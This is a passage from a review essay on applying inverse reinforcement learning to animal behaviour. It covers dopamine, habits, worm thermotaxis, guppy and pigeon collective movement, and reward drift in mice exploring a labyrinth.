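If mice do not compare values, they need another way to find the water. In *Value-free reinforcement learning*, Bennett, Niv and Langdon (2021) propose direct policy learning as a minimal model of how animals learn from the results of their actions. Under this model, a mouse at the last junction of the toy maze, where left leads to water, stores one number, its tendency to turn left. It turns left with probability 1/(1 + exp(−tendency)). The tendency starts at zero and, after each left turn that leads to water, rises by 0.1 × (1 − the probability of that turn). The first success raises the tendency to 0.05 and the probability of a left turn from 50 to 51.2 per cent. A right turn to the dead end leaves the tendency unchanged.

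This mouse never estimates what either turn is worth, but on average it reaches 80 per cent left turns after about 65 runs, 95 per cent after about 250 and 99 per cent after about 1,100. IRL applied at those points would infer water rewards of 1.39, 2.94 and 4.60. The water was the same throughout, so the differences in inferred reward reflect the amount of training.

Hayden and Niv give another example of the information such learning discards. Four actions yield one, two, three and three drops of juice, and partway through training the animal's tendencies to choose them might be 0, 0.1, 0.95 and 0.2. If the animal chooses by a softmax over these numbers, IRL will infer a reward 0.75 higher for the third action than for the fourth, though both yield three drops.

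Some human behaviour looks like the product of this kind of learning. Hayden and Niv discuss an experiment by Palminteri and colleagues in which people learned which of two options won more often, and which of two others lost less often. The experimenters then offered them a choice between the worse option from the winning pair and the better one from the losing pair. People tended to pick the one that had lost less often, as if they had learned which option to prefer in each pair but not how much it was worth. Hayden and Niv acknowledge that models in which the brain computes values but rescales them to the current range of options can also explain many effects of context.

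The main theoretical reply is that a direct learner still needs values in order to learn. Fox and Loewenstein (2025), in *Is there Value in Reinforcement Learning?*, start from the standard formula for improving a policy with adjustable numbers θ:

∇J(θ) = E[ Q(s,a) ∇ log π(a|s) ]

J is the expected discounted reward, and ∇ gives the direction in which changing θ raises a quantity fastest. Here Q(s,a) is the action value under the current policy, without the entropy bonus. Following the formula makes an action more likely in proportion to its value. A common algorithm estimates that value from a single run by adding up the discounted rewards that followed the action.

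In the maze with two junctions, the turn towards the last junction brings no water itself. A mouse that credited each turn only with its immediate reward would never learn to take it. If the water counts as 1 and γ is 0.9, the learner has to credit that turn with 0.9 once the run has ended in water. Fox and Loewenstein point out that this requirement is not apparent in many experiments, because they use single choices, where value equals immediate reward.

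They call the estimate "volatile" because the learner uses it for one update and then discards it. A researcher recording from such an animal as it chose would find no stored action value, though a brief trace might appear after the outcome. In other versions, the learner keeps a fading record of its recent actions and strengthens them all when reward arrives. Fox and Loewenstein say that one could still calculate a value from these quantities. But the learner never does this, so it does not compute values under the definition above.

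In a third arrangement, the actor–critic model, a critic learns the values of states and uses them to calculate prediction errors, and an actor uses those errors to adjust its action tendencies. A brain that works this way does represent a value function, but the critic affects the animal's choice only through the prediction errors that have already trained the actor.

Whether IRL recovers the reward that trained a policy therefore depends more on the policy that learning converges to than on whether the animal stores values. Suppose the direct learner's objective includes the entropy bonus, and water is worth 1.39. Its tendency then stops rising at 80 per cent left turns, which is the soft-optimal policy, and IRL with a reward for water alone recovers 1.39. IRL would recover the same reward from an animal that calculated every value before each turn. In this case the inferred reward correctly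 describes what shaped the behaviour, although the brain need not represent the associated values during choice. Without the bonus, or before learning has finished, IRL can identify which outcome the animal came to favour but misjudge how much it was worth.

### Habits and devaluation

*Habits without values* (Miller, Shenhav and Ludvig, 2019) models an animal that strengthens whatever actions it has recently taken, whether or not they were rewarded. If some other process makes a mouse turn left often enough, the mouse will keep turning left out of habit. IRL would wrongly count each repetition as further evidence of reward. Repetition alone cannot lead the mouse to water in the first place, so the model also needs a goal-directed system.

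Devaluation experiments show when animals take account of outcomes. *Investigating habits* describes an early one by Adams, in which animals learned to press a lever for a reward. The experimenter then paired the reward with a drug that causes nausea, and later returned the animals to the lever with no reward available. Those with moderate training pressed less. Pressing had never led to the spoiled reward, so they must have combined what they knew about the lever with their new aversion to the reward. This is some of the best behavioural evidence against a purely value-free account, but it does not show that animals value food, water and rest on a common scale, because they need only register that the food is now bad.

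After extensive training, animals tend to keep responding even when the outcome has been devalued. This is consistent both with a habit of the kind Miller and colleagues describe and with a stored action value that the animal has not yet had occasion to revise, which is the usual account of habit in reinforcement learning. Nebe, Kretzschmar and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing Human Habits in the Lab*, tried to separate the two explanations by varying how often people made a response independently of its value. More frequent choices in training produced stronger habits at test, and these had little relation to value-based measures of habit. The study does not establish whether the same holds for a rodent that has run to water hundreds of times.

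### Dopamine as a learning rate

Dopamine activity often resembles a reward prediction error, which is a problem for the view that animals can learn actions without computing values. Coddington, Lindo and Dudman (2023), in *Mesolimbic dopamine adapts the rate of learning from action*, address this problem by proposing that dopamine sets how much an animal learns from a trial, and a different signal determines the direction of the change.

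The experiment used thirsty mice with their heads held still. One second after a half-second tone ended, a spout delivered 3 microlitres of sweetened water, whatever the mouse did. About a tenth of the deliveries came without a tone. Over 8 to 10 days, with 100 trials a day, nine mice learned to collect the water faster, partly by starting to lick before it arrived and partly by reacting more quickly when it did. The researchers fitted a value-learning model and a direct policy-learning model with equal numbers of free parameters. The policy model fitted better, by an average of 253 units of log-likelihood per mouse.

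They then built a larger model, a neural network that controls licking. It adjusts its behaviour using a performance error, the gap between its actual and predicted speed in collecting the water. A dopamine-like signal, the sum of responses to the water and to the start of the action, multiplies the size of the adjustment. As the network learns, this signal comes to differ between expected and unexpected rewards, much as a reward prediction error would, though the network calculates no such error.

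Fluorescence recordings from dopamine fibres in the nucleus accumbens, the lower part of the striatum, measured the dopamine responses of mice to water. Mice with larger responses in their first 100 trials prepared less for the water by trials 700 to 800 (r = −0.85) and took longer to collect it (r = 0.81). If larger responses meant larger errors to learn from, these mice should have prepared more and collected the water sooner. In the network, a strong initial reaction to the water produced the same pattern, because it left less room for preparation to develop.

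The key experiment used light to activate dopamine neurons as the water arrived. The pulses were weak and brief, so they only roughly doubled the natural response. Five mice received them only on trials when they had already begun to lick, and six only on trials when they had not. The first group ended up licking less before the water arrived, and the second group licked more (P = 0.002). If dopamine reinforced whatever the animal had just done, the first group should have licked more.

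Treating dopamine as a learning rate explains this reversal. On trials with early licking, the mouse is well prepared and can hardly do better than expected, so its errors tend to be negative, whereas they tend to be positive on trials without early licking. Extra dopamine makes the mouse learn more from either kind of error. Versions of the model in which dopamine carried a signed error, or reinforced recent behaviour, gave the wrong prediction for at least one of the groups.

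Stronger stimulation had the opposite effect. Four other mice licked more when they received half-second pulses at higher power on licking trials. In another experiment, a flash of light preceded stimulation over five sessions. Dopamine neurons came to respond to the flash in seven mice given stimulation 5.5 times the natural reward response, but not in ten mice given stimulation 1.4 times that response. Pulses several times stronger than natural signals are common in the field, and Coddington and colleagues suggest that such pulses add an error signal of their own. The researchers had to let large pulses alter the error as well as the learning rate to fit these results, so their model did not predict all of them in advance.

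The study strongly demonstrates that a signal can look like a prediction error in recordings but act differently when an experimenter manipulates it. It does not show that mice choose routes without computing values, because the groups were small, the mice received water regardless of their behaviour, and they had no options to choose between.

### What else dopamine may carry

Some results fit value learning better. *Dopamine Reward Prediction Error Responses Reflect Marginal Utility* reports a test in monkeys with two gambles that each paid 0.65 ml of juice on average. The first gave 0.5 or 0.8 ml, and the second gave 0.1 or 1.2 ml. A learning model trained on the monkeys' dopamine responses to these amounts assigned a higher value to the second gamble, which the monkeys also preferred.

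In *Prospective contingency explains behavior and dopamine signals during associative learning*, Qian, Burrell and colleagues (2025) trained mice on an odour that was followed by water 75 per cent of the time. When the researchers added water at other times without warning, both anticipatory licking and the dopamine response to the odour fell. When a second odour announced the extra water, licking stayed high and the dopamine response fell much less. Value learning can explain the difference, because the response to the odour should reflect how much it raises expected reward, and unannounced water already raises expectations before the odour arrives. However, the model produced this result only with a suitable choice of states for the waiting period. The main rival the researchers rejected was a model of causal learning, so the study does not rule out the possibility that dopamine acts as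 a learning rate for policies.

Other recent work has found dopamine signals for errors that don't involve value. *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains* (Costa, Shimbo and colleagues, 2025) found that dopamine release in rats tracked errors in predicting neutral cues as well as reward. *Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal* (Greenstreet, Martinez Vergara and colleagues, 2025) identified dopamine signals that depend on how much the animal's action differed from the predicted one. This matters for IRL because the soft prediction errors in the toy maze were the logarithms of the turn probabilities. A signal for unexpected actions would correlate negatively with those errors, even in an animal that computed no values.

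A brain may also represent values that have no immediate effect on choice. Blanco-Pozo, Akam and Walton (2024), in *Dopamine-independent effect of rewards on choices through hidden-state inference*, trained 18 mice to choose left or right. Each choice usually led to one of two reward ports and sometimes to the other. When one port gave rewards often, the other gave them rarely, and the two swapped from time to time. The mice's choices alone could not show whether they learned each port's value separately or inferred which port was currently good. Their dopamine responses showed that they inferred it, because a reward at one port lowered the response to reaching the other on the next trial. Yet activating or inhibiting dopamine neurons at the outcome had no effect on later choices. In the researchers' network model, value learning had trained the actions, while rewards influenced the next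 choice by revealing which port was good.

### What each kind of animal predicts for IRL

These hypotheses make different predictions about the match with neural data and about transfer. Suppose the water moves to the right arm and the mouse learns this without practising the new turn. If the mouse works out values from where the water is, it should immediately start turning right most of the time. If it has stored only action tendencies, it should at first turn left as often as before.

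| | Transfer succeeds | Transfer fails |
|---|---|---|
| **Neural match** | The animal computes values from its current knowledge of outcomes | The animal stores old action values, or a critic has trained its actions |
| **No neural match** | The animal pursues the outcome by a rule that needs no common scale of value | The animal learned its actions directly or by repetition |

The best result for IRL would be an inferred reward that matches neural activity and still predicts behaviour when the required actions change. Even then, the neural signal might not cause the choices, given what Blanco-Pozo and colleagues found, and a different reward might fit equally well. To show that the signal causes the choices, researchers would need to manipulate it and find that choices shift as the model predicts.

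If the inferred values match neural activity but the inferred reward fails to predict behaviour under new conditions, the brain may hold values that are out of date or that serve only to train actions. Alternatively, the animal may be pursuing the water while the model has assigned the reward to the left arm of the maze. The experimenter could conclude that the inferred values relate to something in the brain under the original conditions, but not that the animal is pursuing the inferred reward. The match might also arise because the neural activity reflects surprise at unusual actions or a learning rate.

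If the inferred reward predicts behaviour in a new setting but the values derived from it don't match the neural recordings, the reward would still be a useful summary of the animal's aims. The result would leave open whether the animal computes values. A mouse that simply turns towards the smell of water would pass the transfer test without computing them. An animal that does compute values could also fail to show a neural match, because the researchers may have recorded from the wrong region or picked the wrong one of the many value functions that fit the behaviour.

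When both tests fail, there is a serious possibility that the mouse never computed values, since a mouse with only turning habits would produce this result. A mouse that did compute values could also produce it if the experimenter had misjudged what the mouse knew about the maze. To make the value-free explanation convincing, researchers would have to show that the mouse knew where the water was and still wanted it, and that a model of direct learning or repetition predicted its wrong turns and how quickly it stopped making them.

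## A single fixed reward in worms, rats and birds

The earliest IRL studies of animals assumed that one reward function, fixed for the whole recording, could explain an animal's behaviour. The most detailed of them concerns *Caenorhabditis elegans*, a nematode about a millimetre long with 302 neurons. Researchers can remove a single type of neuron from these worms to test whether an inferred strategy depends on it.

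A worm that has lived at 20°C with plenty of food heads for 20°C when placed on a plate that is warmer at one end, even if the plate has no food. A worm that has lived at 20°C without food avoids that temperature. Neither worm knows its position on the plate or how the temperature varies across it, so it has to steer by what it senses as it crawls. It could respond to the temperature alone, or also to whether the temperature is rising or falling. Yamaguchi, Naoki and colleagues (2018) investigated which it does in *Identification of animal behavioral strategies by inverse reinforcement learning*.

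### Separating drift from purpose

The researchers described a worm's state s by two numbers, the temperature T and its rate of change dT. They modelled its behaviour with Emanuel Todorov's linearly solvable Markov decision process, in which an animal directly chooses the probabilities of its next state rather than choosing from a separate list of actions. The model starts with the passive dynamics, P(s′|s), which are the probabilities of each next state if the animal did not steer. A crawling worm tends to keep going in the same direction, so the researchers assumed that without steering dT stays the same and T changes accordingly, both with some random noise. For example, a worm at 18°C that is warming by 0.01°C per second would most likely be at 18.01°C a second later and still warming at the same rate.

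Steering away from the passive dynamics has a control cost, which the model subtracts from the reward at every step:

control cost = Σ π(s′|s) log [ π(s′|s) / P(s′|s) ]

The sum runs over the possible next states s′. The cost is zero for a worm that drifts, and rises as its movements depart from drifting. The value v(s) is the total future reward expected from a state minus the total future control cost, with no discounting. The best policy is then

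π(s′|s) ∝ P(s′|s) exp v(s′)

which multiplies the drifting probability of each next state by the exponential of its value, and rescales the results so that they sum to 1.

Suppose a worm can become either warmer or cooler, drifting makes the two equally likely, and the warmer state has a value of 1.39 and the cooler one a value of zero. A worm that drifts gets 0.69 on average and has no control cost. One that always steers towards warmth gets 1.39 but has a control cost of 0.69, so it does no better than drifting. Under the formula, the best choice is to become warmer 80 per cent of the time, which has a control cost of 0.19 and leaves 0.92. When all next states are equally likely under drifting, as here, subtracting the control cost has the same effect on choice as adding the entropy bonus of the earlier models. When they are not equally likely, the model can account for some of the worm's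 movement by inertia instead of preference.

Because the policy depends so simply on v, Yamaguchi and colleagues did not have to solve the Bellman equation again for every guess at the reward. They estimated v directly from the worms' movements by maximum likelihood, and then calculated the reward from it:

r(s) = v(s) − log Σ P(s′|s) exp v(s′)

The logarithm is the expected value of the worm's next state minus the control cost, if the worm steers as well as possible. In the example it is 0.92. A state that leads to the same two next states therefore has a reward of 0.58 if its value is 1.50, and a reward of zero if its value is 0.92.

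The researchers divided the combinations of T and dT into a grid and gave each cell its own value. Worms rarely visited some cells, so estimates based on the visits alone would have been erratic. To prevent this, the researchers maximised the log-likelihood minus a smoothness penalty, λ Σ (v(s) − v(s′))², where the sum covers neighbouring cells and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The justification is that animals behave similarly in similar states. In a test on artificial data with a known value function, the penalty cut the squared error of the estimated strategy by 88.1 per cent. But in cells with few visits, the estimate depends more on the neighbouring cells than on what the worms did there.

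The estimated values also depend on the assumed passive dynamics. In the example, a worm that became warmer 80 per cent of the time seemed to prefer warmth by 1.39. If drifting alone would have made it warmer 80 per cent of the time, the same behaviour would imply no preference, and at 90 per cent it would imply a preference for cold of 0.81. Yamaguchi and colleagues assumed bell-shaped noise rather than measuring how worms move when they have no preference, and chose the width of the noise, along with λ, to predict left-out data as well as possible.

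### Fed and starved worms

For each experiment, the researchers placed 80 to 150 worms, all of which had lived at 20°C, at the centre of a 14 by 10 cm agar plate and tracked them for 60 minutes. The temperature gradients ran from 14 to 20°C, 17 to 23°C and 20 to 26°C. Fed worms climbed the first gradient, stayed near the middle of the second and descended the third, as worms seeking 20°C would.

The value function inferred for the fed worms was highest at a steady 20°C. Below 20°C, warming had a higher value than cooling, and above 20°C the reverse was true, a pattern called directed migration. A steady temperature also had a higher value than a changing one, even away from 20°C, a pattern called isothermal migration. Earlier researchers had seen worms crawl in circles at a constant temperature on plates with concentric gradients, and the fit recovered the same tendency from plates with linear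 gradients.

Worms could show directed migration even if warming were not rewarding in itself. A worm that is warming at 17°C keeps moving towards 20°C through inertia, so an agent rewarded only for being at 20°C would also value warming at 17°C. Yamaguchi and colleagues therefore treat the value function as the worm's strategy and the reward function as its preferences, and they draw their conclusions mainly from the value function.

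Starved worms spread out in the colder part of the plate. Their value function had a dip at 20°C and no sign of directed migration, so the researchers conclude that starved worms escape 20°C by sensing the temperature alone. But the isothermal pattern was still present, and holding a steady temperature seems to require some sensitivity to temperature change. The conclusion therefore applies only to how starved worms escape 20°C.

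For the fed worms, the researchers compared the two-dimensional state with a one-dimensional state that contained only temperature. The two-dimensional model predicted left-out movements better (p = 0.0002), which is good evidence that fed worms respond to the rate of temperature change. The researchers also scrambled the temperature records 1,000 times while preserving how readings depended on earlier ones. Both migration patterns were stronger in the real data than in the scrambled data (p < 0.001 for each), so aimless wandering is unlikely to explain them.

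Simulated worms that started at 15, 20 or 25°C and followed the inferred strategy gathered around 20°C. This confirms that the value function can reproduce the behaviour in the data, but does not test whether it transfers to new conditions. The researchers could have tested transfer by estimating v from two of the three gradients and predicting the worms' movements on the third, but their cross-validation divided the recordings into nine equal parts.

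Yamaguchi and colleagues compare directed migration to proportional–derivative control, an engineering method that corrects a system according to both its distance from a target and how fast it is changing. They contrast it with "bang-bang" control, in which the worm's preference would flip abruptly from warming to cooling at 20°C. In an earlier model of this type, worms alternated between straight runs and random turns, and temperature and its rate of change controlled how long each run lasted. The IRL results are weaker evidence against that model than they seem, because the smoothness penalty tends to blur any abrupt switch and the fit did not capture sharp turns, which supplied far fewer data points than the runs. The researchers found no relationship between the inferred function and how often worms turned sharply.

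### Deleting sensory neurons

The researchers repeated the analysis with three genetically modified strains, each missing one type of sensory neuron. AFD and AWC neurons sense how fast the temperature is changing, while ASI neurons detect chemicals. Worms without ASI neurons still gathered near 20°C, and their inferred function contained both directed and isothermal migration. Worms without AWC neurons also behaved normally, and their function was similar to that of intact fed worms. Worms without AFD neurons instead headed for the cold. Their inferred function rose as the temperature fell and did not depend on how fast it was changing.

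This is a causal test because the researchers removed part of the nervous system and observed the effect on the strategy. It shows that directed migration needs AFD neurons. The result for AWC neurons shows that the strategy does not need every neuron that senses the rate of change. Correlating the behaviour with activity in the two types of neuron might not have revealed this difference.

The deletions do not show that a worm computes v. A worm could instead have a simple reflex: below 20°C it keeps going while it gets warmer and turns when it gets cooler, and above 20°C it does the opposite. IRL would attribute directed migration to this worm, although the worm assigns no value to any state. Deleting the AFD neurons would disrupt migration both in this worm and in one that calculated v from T and dT, because both need those neurons to sense temperature. Ikeda, Matsumoto and Izquierdo (2021),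 in *Persistent thermal input controls steering behavior in Caenorhabditis elegans*, later attributed the worms' steering to persistent thermal input, and a rule that turns thermal input into steering would not need values either.

Testing v itself would require studying neurons other than the sensory neurons. The inferred function may give the same value to a worm at 17°C that is warming quickly and to one at 19°C whose temperature is steady. A neuron that represented v should be equally active in both cases, even though the sensations differ. Altering its activity should also change the worm's steering in the way the model predicts. Yamaguchi and colleagues did not record neural activity, but they suggest comparing it with inferred values in animals with more complex brains.

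The cold-seeking of worms without AFD neurons is also hard to interpret as a preference. If the deletion had only removed information about the rate of temperature change, the worms should still have headed for 20°C, but less efficiently. Instead they moved towards the cold. Either the deletion changed what the worms seek, or AFD neurons provide more than the rate of change when worms look for 20°C. The model cannot distinguish these explanations, because it assumes that the worm knows both T and dT and that everything it does follows from its values.

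### Guppies that swim together

Schafer, Wikle and Hooten (2020), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Collective Animal Movement*, applied the linearly solvable model to films of 26 groups of guppies, each with ten fish of the same sex. An experimenter released each group in one corner of a square tank with shade and gravel in the opposite corner. The state consisted of two angles: how far a fish would have to turn to match the group's average direction, and how far to face the shade. Each angle was divided into 36 bins, giving 1,296 states. The Bayesian method gave a range of plausible values for each state instead of a single best estimate.

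States in which a fish swam in the same direction as the group had high value, whether or not it was facing the shade. Schafer and colleagues conclude that guppies value moving together more than heading for shelter. The assumed passive dynamics can strongly affect the inferred values, but the results were similar whether drifting made every next state equally likely or made small turns more likely than large ones.

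The model assigned the highest value to swimming about 45 degrees to one side of the shade rather than straight towards it, which suggests that it was missing something. Schafer and colleagues noticed that many guppies first swam across to the left of the tank, and so had to turn right to reach the shade. The fish may have been following a wall, or their position may have mattered in some other way, but the model's state did not include position. The model could therefore account for the detour only by assigning a high value to swimming at an angle to the shade. The films also stopped when the first fish reached the shaded corner, so they show little about how much the guppies liked being there.

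Before analysing the guppies, Schafer and colleagues tested their method on 200 simulated agents that tried to match their neighbours' direction, and it recovered the agents' known costs fairly well. *Inverse reinforcement learning for objective discovery in collective behavior of artificial swimmers* similarly infers objectives from four simulated swimmers. These simulations show that IRL can work when the animals are reward-maximising agents of the assumed kind, but they cannot show that guppies are such agents.

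### Maps of reward for rats and seabirds

Sezener, Uchibe and Doya published *Obtaining reward functions of rats using inverse reinforcement learning* in 2014, before Yamaguchi and colleagues published what they believed was the first study to identify the strategy of a freely behaving animal with IRL. According to Ke, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Switching Rewards and History Dependency*, Sezener and colleagues mapped the rewards of rats that moved freely in a square area and showed that the maps differed before and after training.

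A change in such a map does not necessarily mean that the rats wanted something new, because training may only have taught them where to find what they already wanted. Researchers can still use fixed rewards to study change, as in this comparison, by fitting a separate reward function to each period and comparing the functions.

Ecologists' records of animal movements often have gaps, because GPS loggers sometimes fail and animals move out of sight. Hirakawa, Yamashita and colleagues (2018), in *Can AI predict animal movements?*, used IRL to fill such gaps for shearwaters, which are long-winged seabirds. Ke and colleagues report that the inferred rewards identified features of the environment that shearwaters prefer, and that males and females differed in their preferences for migration routes.

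Filling a gap is an unusually easy form of held-out prediction, because the researcher knows where the bird was before and after the gap. Success is therefore only weak evidence of what the bird was seeking. The difference between the sexes also need not reflect different preferences, since males and females may differ in how well they fly or what they know about the sea.

Later work on seabirds continued both to fill gaps in tracks and to study route choice. *Improved Activity Forecasting for Generating Trajectories* introduces a faster gap-filling algorithm. Trained on 43 seabird tracks and tested on another 10, the algorithm generated paths closer to the real ones than earlier methods did. Takemura, Suzuki and colleagues fitted IRL to GPS tracks of black-tailed gulls on foraging trips to find out which factors affected the birds' choice of route.

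### Pigeon flocks

A bird in a flock cares about where the other birds are, so a map of places would not explain much about its behaviour. Pinsler, Maag and colleagues (2018), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning of Bird Flocking Behavior*, gave each pigeon its own reward function, a sum of several terms with unknown weights. The terms rewarded staying close to other birds, not crowding them, flying in the same direction and avoiding effort. Two more rewarded flying towards the front and the left of the flock, where leaders are often found.

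The data were GPS positions at 0.2-second intervals. For the main test, the researchers fitted one pigeon's reward to 150 time steps (30 seconds) of a homing flight by nine birds, then compared simulated flight with the real flight over another 150 steps.

| Terms in the reward | Error on fitted data | Error on test data |
|---|---|---|
| Built around the flock's average | 0.39 | 0.39 |
| Separate terms for every other bird | 0.17 | 0.37 |
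| Separate terms for every other bird, plus the flock's average | 0.14 | 0.29 |
| Including position towards the front and left | 0.23 | 0.27 |

The two models that fitted the first half minute best had separate terms for every bird, but none for position towards the front and left. Their errors roughly doubled on the test data, so much of what they had learned was evidently specific to those 30 seconds. The model that included position towards the front and left did best on the test data, but a single pigeon over half a minute is too little evidence that pigeons in general care about this.

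Pinsler and colleagues also ran an early test of transfer for IRL in animals, applying rewards inferred from a homing flight to a free flight around the birds' home. They report that the simulated birds flew sensibly but give no measure of how closely the simulated paths matched the real ones. Nearly any reward for staying close and flying in the same direction would keep a flock together, so the result is weak evidence that the particular weights were right.

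The weights were less convincing as evidence of which birds led. The researchers assumed that pigeon A follows pigeon B if B has an unusually large weight in A's reward. Some sets of terms produced circular hierarchies, in which each bird in a loop followed the next. The terms for position gave more plausible results, but the hierarchy was not consistent between flights. The team that recorded the flights had found hierarchies in the same flocks by measuring how quickly birds responded to each other's turns.

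A likely reason for the inconsistency is that birds in a tight flock move almost identically. If B and C fly side by side, staying close to B also means staying close to C, so A's path reveals little about which of them matters to A. Many combinations of weights then predict A's flight about equally well, and which one fits best depends on small chance differences between flights. These rewards did not include the information in the delays between turns, because they depended only on the birds' positions and motion at each moment.

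### What a fixed reward cannot express

Ke and colleagues note that the studies of worms, rats, shearwaters and pigeons all assume that a single reward function governs all of an animal's behaviour. When researchers know that an animal's motives have changed, as with fed and starved worms, they can fit a separate reward function to each condition. But the fed worms spent an hour on a plate without food. If they had started to behave like starved worms towards the end of that hour, the fit would have blended the two strategies into one reward function that described neither.

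Combining many animals in one fit causes a similar problem. Yamaguchi and colleagues suggest that directed migration lets worms exploit what they know about food, while isothermal migration lets them explore in case there is more elsewhere. A single function estimated from many worms cannot show whether each worm alternates between the two strategies or whether some worms mostly explore while others head for 20°C.

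The error can be severe when an animal's goals alternate regularly. Suppose a mouse shuttles along a corridor between a water port and its home, moving towards the port on 90 per cent of its steps when thirsty and on 10 per cent after drinking. If it takes equally many steps in each condition, it moves towards the port on half of its steps overall. A model with a fixed reward that depends only on position can match that average only by giving the two directions equal value, as if the mouse wandered back and forth with no interest in either end.

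Ke and colleagues simulated an agent that alternated between seeking water and returning home in a small gridworld. All four of their models with several reward functions predicted its behaviour better than a model with one. Because they had programmed the agent to switch between rewards, this result shows only that a single fixed reward predicts behaviour less well when switching occurs.

Adding thirst to the state would solve the problem for the shuttling mouse without changing the reward function, because water could then have a higher reward in thirsty states. The worm model does something similar by including the rate of change, which reflects where the worm has just been. But a researcher can calculate that rate from the worm's track and cannot directly observe thirst in the mouse's. The usual alternative is to let the reward vary over time and infer its changes from behaviour.

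## Rewards that drift over time in maze-exploring mice

Ashwood and colleagues applied dynamic IRL to the mice in the 127-node labyrinth. This method lets the reward of each place vary from one second to the next and estimates the variation from the mice's paths.

### A night in the labyrinth

The recordings come from *Mice in a labyrinth show rapid learning, sudden insight, and efficient exploration* (Rosenberg, Zhang and colleagues, 2021). A tube led from an ordinary mouse cage to a maze about 60 cm square. The maze's entrance corridor split in two, and each branch split again, through six levels in total, giving 63 T-junctions and 64 dead ends. Each mouse moved freely between cage and maze for seven hours in the dark, without being trained or handled, while an infrared camera filmed it from below.

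Ten of the mice were thirsty and ten had free access to water. When a thirsty mouse poked the water port at one of the maze's dead ends, the port released a drop of about 30 microlitres, then nothing for 90 seconds. One of the mice with free access to water barely entered the maze, so Rosenberg and colleagues analysed 19 mice.

All the thirsty mice found the port within 2,000 seconds. The direct route requires six correct choices, and late in the night about 75 per cent of trips to the port contained no mistake. The researchers rotated the maze or its floor by 180 degrees for four experienced mice. Three of them went to the correct port on their next entry without first visiting the place where any scent marks would now have led them. This supports the assumptions in dynamic IRL that a mouse knows which node it is at and how the maze is laid out.

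Even thirsty mice spent 84 per cent of their time in the maze exploring. Rosenberg and colleagues classed anything other than a direct trip to the water or the exit as exploration. For mice with water in the cage, the figure was 95 per cent.

### Goal maps and drifting weights

Giving every node its own reward at every second would require |S| × T numbers, where |S| is the number of nodes and T the length of a run. For runs of 20 seconds in this maze, that is 2,540 numbers, and Ashwood and colleagues had only about 4,000 decisions to estimate them from. They therefore built the reward from a few fixed maps with changing weights:

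r_t(s) = Σ α_k,t u_k(s)

Here u_k(s) is the reward that "goal map" k assigns to node s, α_k,t is the weight of that map at second t, and the sum runs over the K maps. Suppose a water map has a high value at the port and zero elsewhere. If its weight falls from 3 to 0.5 during a run, the port's reward falls to a sixth, although the map stays the same. The model now has (|S| + T)K unknowns, or 294 for two maps.

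The model also assumes that each weight follows a Gaussian random walk:

α_k,t = α_k,t−1 + ε, with ε drawn from N(0, σ²)

Each second the weight moves up or down by a random amount whose typical size is σ. A small σ makes sudden jumps unlikely. Rises and falls are equally likely in this random walk, so any trend has to come from the data.

The fit starts from random maps and weights. The computer holds the weights fixed and adjusts the maps to make the observed actions more probable, with a penalty on large map values. It then holds the maps fixed and adjusts the weights, with a penalty on abrupt changes, and alternates between the two steps until the estimates settle. To score a guess, it works out a soft-optimal policy separately for each second:

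Q_t(s,a) = r_t(s) + γ E[ log Σ exp Q_t(s′,a′) ]

The subscript t appears on both sides of the equation, so in the model a mouse at second 3 plans as if that second's rewards will last forever, then plans afresh at second 4. The model doesn't allow for a mouse that sets out for water already expecting to want to go home afterwards. Ashwood and colleagues considered a version with such foresight, but they thought it unclear which version was more realistic, and theirs was faster to compute.

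The weights vary with the time since the mouse entered the maze but are the same for every run, so a smooth curve is weak evidence that each mouse's motives drift smoothly. If half the mice turned abruptly for home at second 5 and half at second 9, the shared weight would still change in stages or gradually over those seconds.

Ashwood and colleagues tested the method on 200 simulated runs of 50 steps in a 5-by-5 gridworld, where the agent's reward for water declined and its reward for home grew. The method recovered the maps and weights accurately once the researchers matched their order, sign and scale to the true ones. However, the simulated data fit all the model's assumptions, and real mouse behaviour may not.

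### Water first, then home

For the 200 selected runs of the thirsty mice, held-out prediction didn't improve much beyond two maps, and a third map largely duplicated one of the others. The water map had a high reward at the port, and the home map had one at home. The water map's weight started high and fell while the home map's weight rose, and after about six seconds home was more rewarding than the port. Ashwood and colleagues suggest that the mice entered the maze because they were thirsty, and that satiation and fatigue then set in.

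For the mice with free access to water, the researchers selected 207 runs, and two maps again gave the best predictions. One was a home map. They called the other an "explore" map because it had some reward at many nodes, a great deal at one node near home and very little at home itself. The explore map's weight was positive at the start of a run, which drew the mice into the maze, and home became more rewarding later.

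Reward sizes are hard to compare between the two groups because the best-fitting discount factors were 0.7 for the thirsty mice and 0.99 for the others. At six steps away, a reward counts for 12 per cent of its full size for the thirsty mice and 94 per cent for the others.

Dynamic IRL predicted held-out runs far better than two methods with a fixed reward. One was the maximum-entropy method that Ziebart and colleagues had tested on taxi drivers, and the other used a neural network to calculate each node's reward. The researchers also simulated 200 runs of eight steps from each fitted model. With dynamic IRL, 191 simulated runs reached the port, while none did with either fixed-reward method. Of the 200 real runs, 199 reached the port within eight steps.

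A fixed reward on the nodes was bound to do badly on these runs, because the mice passed the same junctions on the way to the port and on the way back. The comparison is good evidence that a mouse's choice depends on more than its current node, but it does not show that the mouse's reward changed.

### Thirst, or an empty port?

A simpler explanation is that the port gives a mouse no more water for 90 seconds after it drinks, so even a mouse that is as thirsty as before has good reason to leave. The direct route takes six steps and nearly all the selected mice arrived within eight, so the inferred reward for home overtook the reward for water at about the time they were reaching the port. A fixed reward for water could produce the same switch if the model's state included whether the mouse had just drunk, but the fixed-reward models in the comparison did not include this.

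The two explanations make different predictions about a mouse that wanders for half a minute before its first drink. If water loses its appeal with time since entry, the mouse should have lost interest by then, but if water loses its appeal only after the mouse drinks a drop, it should still head for the port. The full recordings probably contain many such visits, because thirsty mice began about half their visits by exploring.

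The selection probably removed most of these visits. Ashwood and colleagues wrote each run as a sequence of nodes and counted the insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one sequence into another. They then kept the largest cluster of similar runs, because weights shared by all runs make little sense if the runs have nothing in common. But each mouse made over a hundred visits, so the 200 runs are less than a fifth of the thirsty mice's visits. In the full recordings, Rosenberg and colleagues found that these mice went on exploring after about 90 per cent of their drinks, yet the fit to the selected runs has no explore map.

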